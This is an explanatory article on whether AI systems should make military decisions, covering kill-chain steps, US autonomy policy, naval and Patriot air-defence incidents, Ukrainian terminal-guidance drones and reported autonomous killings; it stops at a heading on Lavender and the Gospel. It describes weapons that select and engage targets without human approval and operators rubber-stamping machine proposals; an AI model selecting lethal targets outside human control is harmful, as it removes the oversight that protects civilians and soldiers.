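# Should AI systems make military decisions on their own? The arguments from law and from what adversaries do

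## Which military decisions could be delegated, and what the dispute is about

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search for targets, recommend attacks and, in some weapons, carry out attacks without a person approving each shot. Governments, soldiers, lawyers, campaigners and software companies disagree about how far armed forces should delegate, that is, let a system make decisions that a person would otherwise make case by case.

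Some weapons have selected their own targets for three decades. Israel's Harpy drone dates from the early 1990s. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, describes it in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. The drone circles over an area for up to nine hours, compares the signals it picks up with a stored library of enemy radars, and flies into the source of a match. Traditional software is enough for this. The open questions are which other decisions should be delegated and what a person must still do.

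### The steps of an attack

American forces call the sequence from detecting a target to striking it the "kill chain". *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps for "dynamic" targets, meaning those that nobody planned to attack that day, such as a formation of enemy tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft comes across.

1. Find (detect). A sensor picks up something that may be a target. Commanders have set the priorities for the search in advance, but software can do the scanning with nobody watching.
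2. Fix (identify). More sensors turn to the object to confirm what it is and exactly where it is. Identification has three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral, what type of vehicle it is and, where possible, what it is about to do. Software can combine the data and propose an answer, which a person may or may not check.
3. Track. Sensors follow the tanks as they move, a job that software can do alone. If the sensors lose them, the staff may have to repeat the fix step, and possibly the find step too.
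4. Target (decide). The staff choose a weapon, estimate the harm to civilians, and check the no-strike list, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may fire. Then they obtain approval to attack. Software can help with the matching and the estimates. The approval is where a person normally decides.
5. Engage (fire). Someone confirms that the tanks are hostile, the order goes to the weapon's operator, and the weapon fires. Here a person can give the command, watch and be ready to stop the attack, or be absent.
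6. Assess. Sensors look at the result and the staff decide whether to strike again. Software can compare the images and recommend a second attack.

The steps may overlap or run in a different order, and the whole sequence may take only minutes. An armed drone can find and fix a target almost at once, and its crew may then complete the last steps without a long approval process. Planned strikes are slower. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), an earlier edition of the targeting doctrine for all the US services, the commander or a delegate approves a ranked list of targets, a military lawyer reviews the selection, and the board that coordinates the work looks one to three days ahead. The statement "a human made the decision" can therefore mean that a person approved the target seconds before the weapon hit it, or days before.

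The Pentagon approved a revision of the doctrine in April 2026 but has not published it, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. Under the earlier rules, a human operator starts every action, whereas the revision provides for systems in which AI starts some of the steps while a person supervises.

### Firing, proposing targets and escalating

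People who argue about "military AI" often have different tasks in mind, and an argument that works for one task may fail for another.

The decision to fire at a target gets the most attention. When it is delegated, the weapon itself completes the engagement, meaning the use of force against a particular target. The Harpy does this against radars. Russia's V2U, a drone that circles until it finds something to crash into, reportedly uses AI to engage targets, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 article in the online law and security journal Just Security.

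Proposing targets happens earlier in the chain. A decision-support system is software that suggests targets or courses of action for a person to approve. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which puts information from many sources on a digital map. Every US regional command used it by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Maven doesn't fire anything, but if officers approve nearly everything such a system suggests, the software has in effect chosen the targets. Whether that happens depends on how people behave under pressure.

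Escalation means widening or intensifying a conflict, at the extreme by using nuclear weapons. A system could advise leaders on how to respond to an enemy's move, or it could have authority to respond by itself. Hardly anyone defends giving it that authority. President Donald Trump told *Time* in April 2026, "I wouldn't allow AI to do it", and called it "a decision that a president has to make" (quoted in Good Morning America, 2026). He was speaking of lethal decisions in general, but presidents don't approve strikes on individual tanks, so his answer applies best to escalation. The Pentagon is, however, pursuing AI for advice. Since March 2025 it has run a project, Thunderforge, to bring AI into military planning, and Amoussou reports that the project leaves commanders the final authority over weapons.

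David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the kill chain from AI that controls it. He calls this "the critical distinction" in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*. The distinction is a sensible place to start, but it can be hard to apply. Software that fires weapons plainly controls the kill chain, while software that lists targets for a hurried officer to choose from falls somewhere between support and control.

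### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No definition has international agreement. The one that people cite most comes from the US Department of Defense, in its Directive 3000.09. The current published text is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Trump ordered the department to revise in June 2026. It has three categories:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets" with no further action by a person.
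- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a human operator selects the target, however advanced its software is and whatever else it does. The weapon may find and identify possible targets, rank the ones an operator has chosen, time the shot and steer itself to impact. A "fire and forget" missile qualifies even though nobody controls it after launch. The category also depends partly on intention and probability, because it includes missiles that start looking for their target only in flight, as long as crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the chosen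 target is the only one in view when the seeker switches on.

A weapon's category also depends on policy, so the same machine can fall into different categories depending on how a force uses it. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. The company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop", meaning in a supervisory role, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call once the drone has identified a possible target. The drone is therefore used as a semi-autonomous weapon, though a change of orders or settings could make it autonomous. An outside observer who inspected it might not be able to tell which way it was being used.

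The hardest phrase to apply is "specific target group". The Department of Defense defines it as a discrete group, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", and excludes a general class of targets or a particular model of tank. The definition becomes harder to apply when the tanks move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have separated to find cover, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one.

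One can argue that nothing important has changed, because an operator chose these tanks and the drones are only finding them again. But unless some sensor followed each tank to its hiding place, the swarm cannot establish that a tank under the trees came from the original formation. It could be attacking anything in the area that resembles a tank, which is much closer to attacking a general class of targets than a particular formation. U.S. Air Force practice supports the view that this is a new choice of targets. When sensors lose a target, people may have to identify it again, and identification comes before approval. On that view, the original approval no longer applies, and a swarm that continues is selecting targets for itself.

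Confining the swarm to a search area reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since other tanks may be there. The department also requires a weapon to finish its engagement within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for more input. This works well if the commander thought about what should happen when the tanks scatter, but it limits the swarm very little if the order amounted to "destroy those tanks wherever they go".

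The label affects how a weapon is reviewed and who is to blame for an unlawful attack. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service, while purely semi-autonomous ones are exempt from that review. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm attacked unlawfully after the formation scattered.

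These definitions do not cover cyber weapons, mines or any system that is not a weapon. Software that only proposes targets, or only advises a leader in a crisis, therefore seems to fall outside the Directive, so the best-known American policy on autonomy appears to deal with only one of the three jobs that AI might do.

### What a person has to do

Popular terms for the same categories describe the human's position. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing by the research staff of the US Congress, describes semi-autonomous weapons as having a human "in the loop", operator-supervised weapons as having one "on the loop", and fully autonomous weapons as having the human "out of the loop".

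American policy has no general requirement for a human in the loop, though many people believe it does, a mistake common even among officers. CSIS quotes Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, saying in 2021 that existing policy demanded a person "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said much the same two months later about lethal force against people. Allen says of Pelini, "He is simply wrong." Even in Pelini's own field, defence against incoming drones, the department permits supervised autonomous weapons and exempts many of them from the senior review.

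Outsiders have also misread the policy. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, recalls that Human Rights Watch took the original 2012 version for a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 update, tried to end the confusion by saying that the Directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

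The department requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a person must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate autonomously, so the human judgment can come entirely before launch. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper that the report quotes, the US government rejected "a fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" because the right level differs with the weapon, the type of warfare and the function within the weapon.

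Many other states and the Red Cross prefer a different standard, "meaningful human control". It sounds stricter because a commander can exercise judgment just once, whereas control suggests continuing influence over what the weapon does. But this standard has no agreed definition either, and how far it differs from the American one depends on the definition chosen. In the swarm example, a commander who knows the area, has good reason to think it free of civilians, and limits the drones to half an hour and a few square kilometres has probably exercised appropriate judgment in the American sense. A strict advocate of meaningful control would object that no person approved, or could have stopped, the attack on each tank. A more lenient one might accept the limits on time and place as enough control.

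*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that human supervisors in real operations end up rubber-stamping the machine's decisions because they have too little time and trust it too readily. If so, an operator-supervised weapon might satisfy the wording of either standard without anyone actually supervising it.

American officials say that people remain in charge in practice. One told Bloomberg, according to Amoussou, that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. Just Security knew of no report that the United States had deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also of no direct official statement that it had not. These accounts describe current practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking any rule about keeping a human in the loop.

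### Who wants what

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, campaigns for a total ban on autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that have called for one.

Others would regulate autonomous weapons. In the UN talks, this usually means a two-tier approach that would prohibit some of these weapons and put the others under requirements such as human control. Many states take this view, as does the Red Cross, which would prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people. Regulation of some kind also has support in Washington. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved rules in 2026. The AI company Anthropic holds a narrower position. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, but its chief executive,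 Dario Amodei, gave unreliability as the reason and said that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense".

A third camp would rely on existing law. The US government does not support a ban and has argued that automated targeting can spare civilians by striking more accurately. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models, which leaves the law as the only limit on how the military uses them. Commanders answer for lethal decisions, but the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used, according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ.

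The Trump administration also wants faster deployment. In his June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that Senator Ruben Gallego's office quoted and objected to. Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Supporters of faster deployment point to rivals. Ross Coffman, a retired Army general, told Task & Purpose that America's adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically.

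## Speed and jammed radio links: weapons that fire without waiting for a person

Supporters of faster deployment argue that in some engagements a person who has to approve the shot will approve it too late, and that in others no radio signal reaches the weapon, so nobody can approve anything. Navies accepted the first point decades ago, when they armed ships with guns and missiles that can fire by themselves, and the war in Ukraine has strengthened the second. Both points hold for some engagements, but people disagree about how widely they apply beyond those.

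### How long a ship has

A missile that skims the waves stays below a ship's radar horizon until it is close, and simple geometry gives the distance at which it appears. From a height h, the line of sight touches the Earth's surface at a distance of about √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. Air bends radar waves slightly downwards, which engineers allow for by using a radius a third larger than the real one, about 8,500 km. With the height in metres and the distance in kilometres, the expression becomes 4.12 × √h. The radar and the missile each have a horizon, and the two distances add up:

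radar horizon (km) ≈ 4.12 × (√antenna height + √missile height)

An antenna 20 metres above the water can therefore detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24) = 27.6 km. The missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew can't spend all of that time thinking. Suppose the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres per second and must meet the incoming missile at least 5 km away. The faster missile passes that point 25 seconds after it appears, and the interceptor needs five to six seconds to get there, so it must leave within about 20 seconds. If the ship also wants time for a second shot, with two seconds to see whether the first one missed, the first interceptor has to leave less than five seconds after the missile comes over the horizon, which gives a person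 time to press a button but not to investigate.

The same assumptions leave about a minute against the slower missile, long enough for a trained officer to look at a display and refuse. So the argument from speed is much weaker for slower missiles than for faster ones, although several slower ones arriving together could use up that minute quickly.

The time available also depends on where the radar is.

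| Radar | Sees a missile at 5 m from | Warning at 300 m/s | Warning at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's antenna at 20 m | 27.6 km | 92 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Ship's antenna at 30 m | 31.8 km | 106 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Aircraft at 3,000 m above the ship | 235 km | 13 minutes | 4 minutes 21 seconds |

A taller mast adds little warning time. An aircraft with a good enough radar gives a ship's officers several more minutes, provided the navy can keep one overhead with a working data link. How little time officers have depends partly on the missiles and partly on what their navy has paid for. But aircraft have to land and links fail, so a ship must be able to survive without them.

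Waiting for a person to act has killed crews. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, killing 37 sailors. The ship carried an automatic gun built to stop such missiles, but the crew had left it on standby.

### What people decide beforehand

That gun was the Phalanx, which American ships have carried since 1980 as their last layer of defence. Its search radar detects an object, and its computer checks whether the object's speed and course make it a threat. A second radar then tracks both the target and the bullets so that the computer can steer the bullets onto the target. The gun hits reliably only within the last kilometre or two, which a missile at 900 metres per second crosses in about two seconds, so the Phalanx has to work automatically to stop such a missile.

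People decide beforehand when to switch the gun to automatic and what limits to set on what it treats as a threat, and they can make it hold fire. The timing of these choices matters because the Phalanx cannot tell whether an aircraft is friendly. In a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target, though both crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of the gun's range.

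Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, directs longer-range missiles and gives the crew more choice. Officers write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, based on a radar contact's speed, height, course, range and identity. When a contact fits a rule, a person must still order the launch in most settings. In the most automatic setting, Auto-Special, the system launches by itself unless the crew stops it with an inhibit switch.

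Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air-defence missile system, offers a similar choice. In semi-automatic mode an operator orders each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires at whatever it has classified as a threat unless an operator stops it. According to MIT Technology Review, operators see the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen rather than the target itself, and the system exchanges coded signals with friendly aircraft to tell them from enemies, a technique known as identification friend or foe (IFF).

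When set to automatic, all three are operator-supervised weapons. Someone makes the most important judgment before anything appears on the radar, by deciding that whatever meets certain criteria, in this place and during this period, will be treated as an attacker. That judgment is easy to get right for a missile flying 5 m above the waves far out at sea, because very little else flies so low and so fast towards a warship.

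### Patriot over Iraq, 2003

The American-led invasion of Iraq was a much harder setting because many friendly aircraft were in the air. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their areas, with eight successes and one probable success. But Patriot missiles also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

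The first was a British Tornado, the second aircraft in a pair returning to an air base in Kuwait late on 22 March 2003. Patriot batteries were not assigned to shoot at aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and the system identified the Tornado as one. Both crew members died. The British investigators' summary, published by The Register (2004), linked the error to a failure of the aircraft's IFF equipment. It also described the American troops as inexperienced and heavily reliant on technology to make decisions, and said they lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

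US Central Command, quoted by Aviation Week, said that the Patriot crew in that engagement had fired "in perceived self-defense" and within the existing rules. So people were in the loop, and they approved the machine's mistake.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk in early April. The software misidentified it as a ballistic missile, and the resulting shot killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Board's public summary does not establish whether a person fired that shot, and its full report is classified.

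The Board found several causes. The IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises before the war. Air-defence units shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was also poorly suited to the conditions, because it was "largely automatic" and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied".

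A good system could do so badly because friendly flights far outnumbered hostile missiles. During the 30-day campaign, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and there were nine hostile missiles. If the software mistook just one sortie in 10,000 for an attack, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. In a war with 1,000 incoming missiles and the same number of friendly flights, the same software would still raise about four false alarms, but they would make up less than half a percent of the total. Whether it is safe to let a weapon fire on its own classification therefore depends heavily on how many friendly aircraft and hostile missiles are in the sky, which no laboratory test of the weapon alone can measure.

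The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require a largely automatic design. It still recommended more operator oversight and control, along with better IFF, shared data and safe corridors for returning aircraft, because it thought future wars would probably bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. That recommendation has a drawback, because an operator with time to question a contact over Iraq may not have that time during a barrage.

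### The Vincennes, 1988

More human control would not have been enough to prevent the shootdown of Iran Air Flight 655. The cruiser USS Vincennes fired on the airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that all 290 people on board died. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the airliner's flight correctly, but the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

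According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988), American commanders had received clearer authority after the attack on the Stark to act on signs of hostile intent before anyone shot at them. On the morning of 3 July, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers learned of a possible threat about four minutes before the decision and spent much of the remaining time on the gunboats and a jammed gun.

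Early in the flight, an operator picked up a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. It may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had set the equipment to listen at the airfield's distance and had to adjust it by hand to follow the airliner. The code never appeared again, but the crew kept identifying the aircraft as an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial flight, but nobody followed up. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings.

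Rogers held off when an officer asked to engage at 20 miles, because the ship had detected none of the electronic signals expected from a fighter. Then a sailor began reporting, repeatedly and eventually by shouting, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. The display at that sailor's station would have shown it climbing. The officer whom Rogers trusted to interpret the air picture could have checked the altitude on the nearest console, but passed the reports on without doing so. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said later. When Rogers gave the order to fire, the airliner was about nine miles away and above 13,000 feet.

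Medical experts called in by the investigators suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure what they are looking at may reject data that don't fit. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* quotes the investigation's similar finding that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought they were probably not decisive, given how little time and certainty Rogers had. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". The crew of another American warship, USS Sides, was under less pressure. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the Sides was watching the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile only seconds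 before the launch.

The computer was right and the crew was wrong, as supporters of automation can fairly point out, but an automatic launch rule might still not have spared the airliner. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, a task its designers had left to people, so a rule would have had to rely on other signs. The airliner's climb might have counted in its favour. But crews in the region had standing guidance to label every contact coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", which Crist set out to correct afterwards. A launch rule built on that label could have killed the same 290 people, perhaps when the airliner was 20 miles away rather than nine.

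A person helps most when checking something that the machine or the rest of the crew might have got wrong. The Patriot crew had little other information to check against. The officers on the Vincennes had the correct information on their screens, but at the end they had less than a minute to read it.

### Jamming and the last kilometre in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone pilots usually have time to decide, but they often lose the radio link. Most small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video. Drones now account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). An army that relies so heavily on drones has a strong reason to keep them flying when the signal fails.

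The radio link between a drone and its pilot fails in several ways. Portable jammers that Russian units put around valuable equipment block signals within about 200 to 300 m, where the pilot needs the most control. Larger jammers cover much wider areas. Hills and buildings cut off the signal as the drone comes down low, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfere too. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, a long time when the target is a moving truck. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes these problems, covering the period up to the end of 2024 and drawing on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

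The remedy for jamming is terminal guidance, in which a small computer on the drone uses the camera to fly the last stretch. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and flips a switch. One algorithm then tracks the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps flying toward the target. One terminal guidance module, from the company The Fourth Law, costs about $50 to $100. Under the definitions in American policy, a drone guided this way is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person selected the target.

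Once the link is lost, nobody can change that choice. A drone that locks on from 1 km away and flies at 100 km/h takes 36 seconds to reach its target. If a civilian car pulls up beside the truck in that time, the pilot can't call the drone off, though the same is true of an artillery shell.

The technique works, but it is harder to say how well. CSIS reports that it raises the share of successful strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews can often use one or two drones on a target where they used to need eight or nine. The 10–20% baseline is disputable. In 2024, a Ukrainian official said that most units hit their targets 30–50% of the time, with rates as low as 10% among new pilots, and forecast about 80% with AI, according to The Christian Science Monitor. If the official was right about most units, AI guidance multiplies their hits by 1.4 to 2.7, which is valuable but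 much less than the gain CSIS reports. All these figures come from interviews, not from a published count of strikes. A "success" can also be approximate, because the drone will probably hit the tank but not necessarily its weak point.

CSIS reports that the range of target recognition had grown from about 300 m to an average of 1 km in combat by the end of 2024, or 2 km in good conditions. The manufacturer ZIR told CSIS that its kit can operate autonomously up to 3 km away, with a precision of about 90 cm, against vehicles moving at up to 64 km/h. The makers of a rival system, VGI-9, claim 80 km/h. But a front-line pilot whose unit had tested AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground.

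Better evidence that the basic function works comes from Russian forces, who intercepted the video feed of a Ukrainian drone. The footage, described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, shows the drone locking on to its target and continuing after losing the signal. Pilots have also become convinced. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), one recalls a strike 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

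In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. According to Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, terminal guidance spread to short-range drones on a large scale in 2025 and to "middle strike" drones, which fly further, in 2026. By October 2026 the Ukrainian news site LB.ua was asking, in *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), why jamming might be losing its effect and whether decoys could fool the drones instead. Long-range drones have also become more autonomous. At the end of 2024, operators of the Lyutyi, which Ukraine sends against Russian refineries, still flew the final approach largely by hand. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026), the defence ministry describes drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images, then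 switch from manual to autonomous control for the final approach.

### Have drones chosen their own targets?

With terminal guidance, a person chooses the target. There are fewer reports of drones choosing their own targets, and the evidence for those reports is weaker.

The earliest well-known case is from Libya. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that Kargu-2 drones, made by the Turkish company STM, were among the weapons that had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020. The panel wrote that the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they were operating that way at the time or that they had killed anyone, and STM has said that an operator has to approve a strike. Headlines about the first killing by an autonomous weapon went beyond what the panel had found.

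In a later claim, a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist that fully autonomous drones, set to destroy anything in a given area, had been tested two years earlier, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024 and adds that the drones, in what their users called "Terminator mode", reportedly killed Russian soldiers, but it treats the report as unconfirmed. The claim appears to rest on one person's word. CSIS researchers, who were interviewing Ukrainian officials and manufacturers in the same period, concluded that full autonomy had not reached the battlefield, though they could have missed a secret trial.

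The best-documented case is from 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts think that drone was working without an operator. It had a camera but no antenna for contact with one, and none of the about six drones in its group was transmitting. The Russians had not encrypted the contents of its Nvidia minicomputer, so the experts could examine stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had learned to recognise.

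The missing antenna is the most telling detail, because a drone that cannot receive orders is at least on its own after launch. The onboard computer does not prove autonomy. A year earlier, investigators had found the same type of Nvidia computer in a Russian Shahed attack drone that also had a radio modem, through which an operator could fly it by hand from up to 150 km away, according to Litnarovych in *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI‑Powered Shahed‑136 Drone*. However, the evidence all comes through Ukrainian officials and experts, and although Times reporters examined two wrecked drones of this kind, their article does not show the wreckage of the one used in the fatal attack.

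How autonomous the drone was is also debatable. An operator had apparently programmed it to fly to that petrol station and look for something like a propane tank. If the station was the target, the drone only chose where to hit it, as some guided missiles do. The weapon was autonomous if the target was the tank, because the drone selected it. The deaths don't show which was the target, because the drone never reached a tank and, according to The Insider, exploded at a nearby building it failed to get round. Experts quoted in Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) nevertheless believe that these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop.

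Fedorov said Ukraine is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. Meduza knew of no deaths from those attacks. Some borderline weapons are already in regular use. Ukraine's American-designed Hornet is said to identify targets by itself, but Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* found it very difficult to establish exactly what the AI does.

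### From stopping missiles to attacking people

The ship case is persuasive because several facts hold at once. The attacker has chosen the moment, the crew may die if they wait even a few seconds, and almost nothing harmless looks like the target. The target has nobody in it, and the crew can switch the system off when the danger has passed. The argument is weaker when some of these facts are missing, even if the attack is just as fast.

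Defence against drones is the most similar case. Drones have no crew and may arrive in large numbers, so an automatic gun or interceptor can make sense for the same reasons as a Phalanx. But even against drones, a weapon doesn't always need to fire without a person's decision. The operator of Ukraine's LITAVR interceptor confirms the target by eye and presses a button before the interceptor flies to it by itself, from up to 2 km away.

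The United States is also trying to speed up its drone defence by cutting administrative delays. In September 2026 Hegseth told officials to treat delays in handling counter-drone requests as operational risks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The memo targets slow safety reviews and radio-frequency permits, as well as software approvals that take months when they should take days or weeks. A revised version dated 5 November orders officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction", Vincent (2026) reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. As Vincent describes them, neither memo addresses whether a person approves each shot.

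A missile that arrives in 31 seconds is a reason to let a weapon fire without waiting for a person, but not to shorten the safety review that comes months before. The Patriot accidents suggest that such reviews matter more when people will have no time to correct the weapon later. The directives also cover bases inside the United States, where nearly everything in the air is harmless, so even a very accurate system may raise more false alarms than real ones.

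Jamming extends the argument for autonomy to attacks as well as defence. But it mostly supports terminal guidance, where the drone steers itself to a target the pilot has chosen, rather than letting the drone choose the target. Local jammers reach 200 to 300 m, and a drone can lock on from about 1 km, so the pilot can select the target before losing the signal. For wider jamming, the VGI-9 has a cruise-control mode that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until the pilot can take over on the far side of the jammed zone. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which no one can jam.

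That leaves moving targets deep behind the front, beyond the reach of any radio link. Against these, a force may have to choose between a weapon that selects its own target and no attack at all. The loss from holding back is usually smaller than on a ship, because the drone can break off and the attacker loses only a cheap aircraft and an opportunity. But a gun that fires and escapes today may kill soldiers tomorrow, and their commander could reasonably say that hunting it is also defence.

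Whether such a hunt is acceptable depends largely on how distinctive the target is. Israel's Harpy is an offensive weapon with plenty of time to strike, but it hunts radars, which emit a signal that few other objects send. Even so, its maker later built a related weapon, the Harop, with a camera and a link that let an operator watch and call off the attack. People are much less distinctive than radars. ZIR's software has separate classes for infantry, civilian cars and minivans, among others, but recognising a person with a rifle does not establish whether that person is trying to surrender.

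The source described the alleged test near Chasiv Yar as an order to destroy anything in a given area, which neither speed nor jamming explains. Ukraine has another motive for wanting such weapons. CSIS found broad agreement among Ukrainian commanders that machines should replace soldiers in direct combat, because Russia has far more soldiers to lose. That is a serious reason, but it concerns manpower and would apply equally if the radio link were perfect and there were an hour to decide.

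## AI that proposes targets for people to approve

When a decision-support system proposes a target, a person must approve it before forces attack it with an ordinary bomb or missile. Officials who defend these systems usually cite that approval. But the person protects civilians only if they have the time and information to find mistakes, and if their superiors want the mistakes found. Accounts of the wars in Gaza and Iran suggest that these conditions were not always met.

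### From data to a strike

An army first collects data such as satellite images, radar signals, phone records and lists of known fighters. Some software compares shapes in the images with pictures of tanks or missile launchers. Other software scores people by how closely their contacts, phones and movements resemble those of known fighters. Any object or person that passes a threshold becomes a proposed target, which an analyst reviews before it goes to a commander for approval.

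A reviewer can catch some errors much more easily than others. If the software mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, a person looking at the same image may well see a bus. Errors caused by outdated data are harder to catch. If a database still lists a building as a barracks years after it became a school, an analyst who checks the proposal against that database will find no discrepancy.

Lowering the threshold can also add mostly non-fighters to the list, even while most of the list remains correct. Suppose 2.3 million people live in a territory and 30,000 of them are fighters. With a strict threshold, the software picks out 80% of the fighters and 0.12% of everyone else. The list then holds 24,000 fighters and about 2,700 other people, so about nine in ten names are correct. If a commander who wants more targets lowers the threshold, the software might pick out 90% of the fighters and 0.5%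 of everyone else. The list grows by about 11,600 names, but only 3,000 of them are fighters, so about three quarters of the additions are mistakes, even though 70% of the whole list is still correct. These numbers are invented, but something similar will happen wherever civilians greatly outnumber fighters.

If software proposes targets faster than analysts can check them, commanders must find more analysts, let some targets wait, or accept shorter reviews.

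### Lavender and the Gospel

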